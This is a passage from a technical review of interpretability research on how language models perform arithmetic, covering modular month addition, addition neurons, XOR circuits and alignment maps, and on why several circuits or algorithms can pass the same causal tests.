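When a user asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. A model's description of its own method can suggest an algorithm to test, but it isn't evidence that the model uses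 that algorithm.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Unlike the work above, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compared two written-out algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. The model might therefore move six places round that circle from August to February, which would be addition modulo 12. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14 as it would for any other sum, and then convert 14 to February.

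Llama-3.1-8B's errors already suggest that it uses ordinary addition rather than moving around a circle. On questions about months, it was right 100% of the time when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when it was larger. Questions about weekdays and hours showed the same pattern. If the model were moving around a circle, passing December should be no harder than any other move.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They searched at the last token, before and after each MLP layer. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy (IIA, in percent) on test pairs at layer 18. For addition, the starting value is $a$ and the amount to add is $b$.

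| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points after the layer-18 MLP, as one expects where a computation takes place. The drop is less clear for ordinary addition, because DAS could not separate $a$ from $b$ well even before the MLP.

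These scores may be somewhat too high, because nearly every question in the test pairs must also have appeared in training. Only about 190 of the 288 questions about months passed the filter for correct answers, and the researchers drew 3,584 training pairs and 512 test pairs from those questions. The IIA for the answer also can't distinguish the two algorithms, because both predict February.

### Moving sums between tasks

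Patching between tasks can test whether the activations for "six months after August" hold the sum 6+8=14 or only a position on the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues patched these activations into an unrelated sum such as "3+5=", using the subspaces they had found for the answers to each task. If the activations hold 14, the model should now output 14. If they hold only the position, which 14 and 2 share, the model should be no more likely to output 14 than 2.

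In over 60% of cases, the model output the full sum or the full sum plus 100. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them led to different numbers. The patch never raised the probability of a month. The extra 100 (114 instead of 14, for example) may arise because sums in month questions never reach 100, so the activations may not specify the hundreds digit.

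This experiment also showed where many of the mistakes come from. The model often answers questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly. Patching from questions it got wrong into a sum still produced the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had evidently added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

Patching in the other direction also had the predicted effect. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated question about months. On month questions, patching worked about as often as the model answers correctly without it. It worked at least 40% of the time on each of the three kinds of question.

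The evidence is weaker for weekdays than for months and hours, because the researchers chose the number for Monday after seeing the results. Their predictions matched the model's outputs only when they counted Monday as 5 rather than 1. When they later steered the model towards particular sums, the best match came from counting Saturday as 0. The two numberings may be compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the model seems to use mainly the last digit for weekdays.

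### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write the sum. If $d$ is a neuron's output vector and $R$ holds the directions of the subspace for the answer, they measured

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the neuron writes only within that subspace and 0 if it writes entirely outside it. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4. They make up about 0.2% of the layer, and they include all but one of the neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours.

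| Task | Accuracy, model unaltered (%) | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |

Every other layer kept working in these tests, so the last column shows that the 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution, not that they can add without the rest of the network. Most of the remaining addition errors involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that help with larger sums.

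The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector lies mostly in the plane of a circle with the same period. On "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which is at 72° on the circle with period 10. The output vectors of the neurons with period 10, each scaled by the neuron's activation, add up to a vector that points approximately to that angle, although no single neuron's output does so reliably. Neurons with other periods do the same on their own circles. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if these neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones.

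Each of Llama's neurons also multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up-projection, after passing the gate through a nonlinear function. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, such as 15:00, and the up-projection responds to amounts that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six hours. Because the neuron multiplies the two, the argument that a layer can't compute an exact sum feature in one step doesn't apply to it. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between the gate and the up-projection in this way, but none of them do on ordinary addition.

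This may be part of the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find, although they looked mainly in GPT-J, whose neurons have no gate. Feucht and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. They also steered the model by changing its position on the circles. This worked on average, but they had to make the change ten times as large as the model's normal values, and it largely failed on some prompts. Other parts of the model evidently also contribute to the answer.

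### Sums in words and in code

Most of the evidence for heuristics came from bare sums. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons when a problem is written as a short story or as Python code. They studied three Llama models and ensured that the last token before the answer was always the position to examine. In each format, they used attribution patching to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer, patched those exactly, and kept the best 200.

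The lists for the three formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, leaving only the shared neurons active in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all the faithfulness if the lists were long enough. Removing the shared neurons did much more damage than removing random ones. The researchers left the attention heads and early layers intact throughout, so these tests provide little evidence about how a model extracts the numbers from a story.

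Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected over 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that failures in one format mostly come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the model using a different circuit.

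The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The two runs had the same numbers, and the copied neurons are in layers where the model has already formed much of the answer, so patching them could supply the finished sum, as patching a head that copies a result does. The experiment shows that later layers can use these activations whatever the format of the problem, but not that the model would have computed them the same way in each format.

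The labels also matched only partly across formats. Of the shared neurons for addition, 53.9% had exactly the same set of heuristic families in all three formats, compared with an average of 30.6% for the four operations. For addition, the labels in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.83. Some of the mismatch may come from the cutoff, since a neuron whose overlap with a pattern falls from 0.61 to 0.59 loses that label.

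### One mechanism or several?

| Account | Model studied most closely | Place |
|---|---|---|
| A bag of heuristics | Llama-3-8B | Neurons in MLP layers 16 to 31 |
| The Clock algorithm on a helix | GPT-J | MLP layers 14 to 18 form the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer |
| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the equals sign |
| An ordinary sum, then a conversion | Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly the MLP in layer 18 |

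Differences between the models could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because the study that found heuristics and the study that found a helix both included GPT-J.

Much of the difference between the accounts seems to come from describing the same activity at different levels. On its own, the neuron that responds to a multiple of 5 plus a number with remainder 1 looks like a heuristic, or like one entry in a lookup table. The outputs of all the neurons with the same period add up to an angle on a circle, as the helix account describes. "The sum ends in 5" is both a heuristic and a position on the circle with period 10, while "the sum is between 150 and 180" is a rough size.

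The accounts also describe different stages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum becomes available in layer 18. The closely related Llama-3-8B seems similar, since Naganna and colleagues' probe first read the answer correctly more than half the time at layer 19. But 13 of the 16 layers in which Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons come after layer 18. Those layers contain 2,600 of the 3,200 neurons, including the one for results between 150 and 180. Many of the heuristics may therefore convert a sum that the model has already computed into an answer. The labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned for bare sums in Llama-3-8B fit this interpretation, since about 1,800 were based on the result and only about 400 on a single input.

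Patching between tasks shows that Llama-3.1-8B computes the ordinary sum as an intermediate variable and uses it in several tasks. "No single algorithm" is therefore a misleading description of this model, even if many small rules carry out the addition. The claim that models use the Clock algorithm also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that the step between the inputs and the sum is a rotation.

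### An experiment that would decide

A good first step would be to test what the accounts have in common. A researcher could take "36+59=" as the base and "21+47=" (68) as the source, and copy only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 from the source into the base after the layer that forms the sum. These circles determine the last digit. If the model keeps the last digit and the rough size of the sum as separate variables, it should answer 98, the number ending in 8 that is closest to 95. An answer of 68 would mean that the swap had carried over the whole sum, and scattered answers would count against separate variables. But an answer of 98 would not show how the layer computes the last digit, because the accounts based on heuristics, lookup features and angles all predict it.

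To settle that, the researcher could examine how the layer's output changes with its inputs. Questions about hours in Llama-3.1-8B would suit this test because DAS can separate the starting hour from the number of hours to add. On the circle with period 10, the output should be at 72° for "four hours after 18:00" and at 108° for "five hours after 18:00". The researcher would keep the starting hour fixed and move the number of hours to add from 4 to 5 in small steps, along the curve on which the model represents numbers.

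A second measurement, the length of the output on a circle, needs only ordinary inputs. In the Pizza algorithm, the output is shorter when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On the circle with period 10, 18 and 4 are at 288° and 144°, so their output should be about 0.31 times as long as the output for 18 and 8, which are at the same angle. In the Clock algorithm, the two outputs should be equally long.

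| Procedure in the layer | Angle as the input moves from 4 to 5 | Length when the numbers are far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Turns steadily from 72° to 108° | The same |
| Pizza | Turns steadily from 72° to 108° | Shorter |
| Lookup table | Stays near 72°, then jumps to about 108° | No fixed relation to distance |

The main risk is that a jump might be caused by strange activations, since the model never normally represents 4.5 hours. The researcher could check this by fitting the curve without some of the whole numbers, then seeing whether the points it predicts for those numbers produce the right sums. The experiment would also be worth repeating in GPT-J, whose neurons can't multiply two inputs as Llama's can. The two models may well add in different ways even though both represent numbers on circles.

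## When several locations or algorithms pass the same tests

Researchers have proposed competing algorithms for modular addition and for the addition that language models do. Better tests will settle these disputes only if they can single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues investigated whether tests can do this, using networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations and check each one.

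### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For their main example, Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that still gave all the right answers.

They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. An AND gate is 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate is 1 when at least one is. NAND and NOR give the opposite outputs. An assignment was valid if the researchers could divide each neuron's activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1 that always matched the gate's output. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average and 45,543 in total.

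They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate variables. They found 159 perfect minimal alignment maps. A map is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1, and minimal if no other perfect map subsumes it. Both algorithms had perfect maps, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where.

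Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid interpretations of a circuit from a second XOR network. One neuron is a NAND gate in half of them and a NOR gate in the other half, depending on where the boundary between 0 and 1 lies.

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with boundary at −0.003 | Value with boundary at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
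| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting gate | | NAND | NOR |

The neuron has three activation levels, but a variable in a logic circuit can have only two values. If the researchers had allowed variables with three values, they could have described the neuron as counting the 1s and would not have had to choose between the gates.

Some of the other explanations differ only in notation. For the second network, the researchers tested 56 logical formulas for XOR, and only four had a perfect alignment map. Two of these, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", were

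$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\bigl((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\bigr)$$

These formulas describe the same procedure with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate variables, and they map to the same neurons. The remaining two formulas add a redundant step. Ignoring differences in notation and redundant steps leaves one algorithm for this network, though its OR variable could still lie in either of two neurons. The other 52 formulas failed, so IIA was a demanding test in this setting, where each variable had to correspond to particular neurons.

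### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on many networks, this time with various logic gates as the task. The median number of explanations rose steeply as they widened the hidden layers. The medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation.

| | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
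| Perfect minimal alignment maps | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The networks have more interpretations than the researchers counted, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute rose from one to four. It did not change significantly beyond four. The researchers had expected the number to fall because a network with more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer alternative explanations for each task.

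Their largest network learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of images. Its first hidden layers had 128 neurons each, but the last three had only three neurons each. They searched this narrow final part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each one, attached to the complete earlier part, forms a valid circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209.

The MNIST check shows that a network can have many circuits even when it is larger and its data are more realistic. It provides less evidence about algorithms, because the researchers counted the circuits without interpreting them. They also had to make the last layers unusually narrow to be able to list the circuits.

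### Matching any network to any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to correspond to a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible because it can rotate the activations first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. It proves that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

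- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
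- The unaltered network gives the right answer to every input.

If we ignore rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens.

To see how the proof works, let $\phi$ be the alignment map. An interchange intervention applies $\phi$ to the activations from the base and the source, replaces the coordinates that stand for the variable $p$, and converts the result back:

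$$\hat h = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{p},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

The proof constructs $\phi$ layer by layer, as follows:

1. Choose $\phi$ so that each coordinate has a different value for every input. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs.
2. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. This combination contains everything needed to work out the candidate's prediction.
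3. Define $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the combination into activations from which the rest of the network produces that prediction. Infinitely many activations will do, so each combination can have its own, which keeps $\phi$ reversible.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 6, 8). A researcher can make the algorithm that first computes $a+b$ fit by choosing a map that converts the swapped coordinates into activations for an answer of (4 + 6) + 3 = 13. They can make the algorithm that first computes $b+c$ fit by choosing a map that leads to 1 + (6 + 8) = 15. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between the two algorithms lies entirely in the map.

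### Experiments with flexible maps

Proving that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it, so the researchers trained maps made from reversible neural networks and compared them with linear ones, first on the network that compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the fit of the candidate algorithms that compute a relation within a pair fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With the reversible-network maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so IIA no longer showed where the variables were. Even an untrained network reached over 80% IIA with these maps.

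One candidate, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, remained at about 50% with every kind of map. The network's activations seem to contain this information, so the researchers suspect that their map was not powerful enough. In practice, even a flexible map may not fit every algorithm.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification (IOI). The candidate algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps gave a perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

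The flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data. They had evidently learned to handle particular names rather than the order of names in general. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal this, so a held-out test needs new input values as well as new combinations.

### Why restrict the map?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. An early view held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's. A series of "triviality arguments", which Geiger and colleagues recount in their paper on computational explanation, convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction as a stricter account, since it also requires interventions on the system and the algorithm to have matching effects.

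One of their examples shows why even this requirement leaves a lot of freedom. In it, a system compares two pairs of objects and has only two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other records the final answer, which is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Neither variable records whether the second pair matches, but the two together determine it. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. One can therefore redescribe the system as having a variable for each pair, and the interventions still correspond, although changing one of the new variables may require changing both of the old ones together.

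Geiger and colleagues point out that looser rules for maps can lead us to attribute too many representations to a system. They think the best way to study which maps are acceptable is to look at generalisation and prediction. This favours the linear maps in the IOI experiments over flexible maps that failed on new names. The linear maps' success depended on whether the model had learned the task.

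Another reason to prefer linear maps is that attention heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can read a variable that lies along a direction in one step. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, the model's next layer is unlikely to be using the variable in that form. A rotation also can't multiply or compare two quantities, so it is less likely to perform the algorithm's computation itself.

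Models may encode some information non-linearly, and a linear search would miss it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists the helix of numbers among the evidence for this. However, a linear search can still find each circle in the helix, because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. Linear maps can also fit too easily. For example, DAS found the variables of candidate algorithms in very wide random networks, and in some of the IOI experiments, linear maps had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy.

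The paper containing the proof recommends linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, but otherwise finds no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Until there is one, it seems sensible to report the IIA for maps at several levels of complexity, on both the trained network and an untrained one.

### Different circuits for the same task

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search on different inputs and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word.

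The researchers divided words into four bands by how common they were in the models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three samples of prompts for each condition and found a circuit for each sample by removing connections one at a time. This gave 75 circuits across the five models.

Circuits found for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. This difference was statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between repeated searches within a band, so the models may not use different circuits for common and rare words.

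The researchers tested whether the differences mattered by adding the connections found in only one condition to those shared by all five. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with words from their own condition.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain in accuracy, own condition (points) | Gain in accuracy, other conditions (points) |
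|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped almost as much in the other conditions, but the same number of random connections added at most 3 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did almost no better. The models therefore seem to copy common and rare words in the same way.

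The results also suggest that, when combining repeated searches, it is better to keep the connections that most searches find. Keeping only the connections that every search finds discards some that can substitute for one another. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Including those found in at least three conditions closed almost all of the gap.

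The choice of test can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections the search had selected. In the largest model, the looser test raised the accuracy of the strict intersection by 85 percentage points, which would make a very incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

The individual circuits are evidently not fully interchangeable, which fits less neatly with a single mechanism, although the model may still do the same thing for all words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words had more connections. In a second task, on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rare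 words were not consistently larger and did not have this advantage.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The circuits for the two cues differed in both their connections and what they did. The researchers also discuss other work in which changing the sentence template in IOI led to systematically different circuits. Their result is therefore specific to word frequency, and it leaves open whether the models treat rare words differently at particular token positions or within a single head or layer.

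### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

If overlap between circuits is a poor guide, we would like to compare the computations more directly. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Comparing whole sets of implementations avoids the problem that one algorithm can have many circuits.

Their method, the one they tested on list-checking transformers, approximates this by sampling variants of each network that differ only outside its circuit. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can convert each into the other with little error. If variants are closer to their own originals than to the other network $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score is

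$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round has two comparisons. If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own original in about half the comparisons, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If every variant is closer to its own original, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Earlier researchers had found that models within each family use the same circuit but the two families use different ones. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent, which suggests that a researcher could interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one. But two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with particular GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

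They also proved bounds that connect activations to interpretations. Let $r$ be the difference between two networks' activations and $D$ the distance between their interpretations' sets of implementations. Leaving out several error terms, the bounds are

$$\frac{r}{L+1} \le D \le r + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2$$

where $L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how widely the implementations of each interpretation vary. Similar activations are good evidence of a shared interpretation only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. With unrestricted alignment maps, almost any circuit implements any interpretation, so these terms are as large as possible and the upper bound is useless.

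A practical weakness of the method is that it relies on a circuit to identify which parts can be safely altered. If the circuit leaves out a part that matters, altering that part may change the procedure and not just its implementation.

### Choosing among explanations

One response to multiple explanations is to accept any that predict a model's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Their XOR results don't undermine this response, since it doesn't require a unique explanation. The flexible maps are a bigger problem, because on familiar names they gave perfect control over the output of models that had learned nothing. Control alone is therefore too easy to achieve, and a better requirement is that an explanation predicts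 the effects of interventions on new kinds of input.

The toy results are a more serious problem for choosing the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. In their second XOR network, preferring short formulas would remove the redundant steps but would not determine which neuron holds the OR variable. Simplicity can also mislead in language models, because the smallest faithful circuit leaves out backup heads that the model has.

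Requiring several independent methods to agree is a better option, and Méloux and colleagues consider it promising. Their results do not show that it fails, because they counted the explanations that passed each test separately, not those that would pass several different tests. They also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which researchers have to explain the whole network and justify leaving any part out.

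Agreement between methods is informative only if they can fail independently, which is less likely when they share contrast prompts. Methods may also agree about what a circuit does but disagree about its connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by only 0.28 to 0.60. Like the old circuits, though, the new ones had no consistent advantage on the words used to find them. The conclusion that the models do not specialise by word frequency is therefore much better supported than any one list of connections.

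### From XOR to language models

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise. If two explanations agree on all four and on every swap between them, no other input can distinguish them. Language models accept practically unlimited inputs, so an explanation that passes one set of tests can still fail another. Information also flows only one way between positions, which rules out some locations.

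Language models are much larger than the XOR networks, which should allow more explanations, but they also learn many more tasks, which should allow fewer. The XOR networks had at most five neurons per layer and learned at most six tasks, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger in a language model.

The copying experiments show that circuits can be non-unique in transformers too, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters. But those circuits seemed to carry out the same computation, whereas some of the XOR explanations assign incompatible functions to the same neuron. None of these studies found two incompatible algorithms that, with linear maps, both passed tests on new input values in a trained language model. To look for such a case, a researcher could test many candidate algorithms for one task and report how many pass, and in how many places, instead of reporting only the best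 fit.
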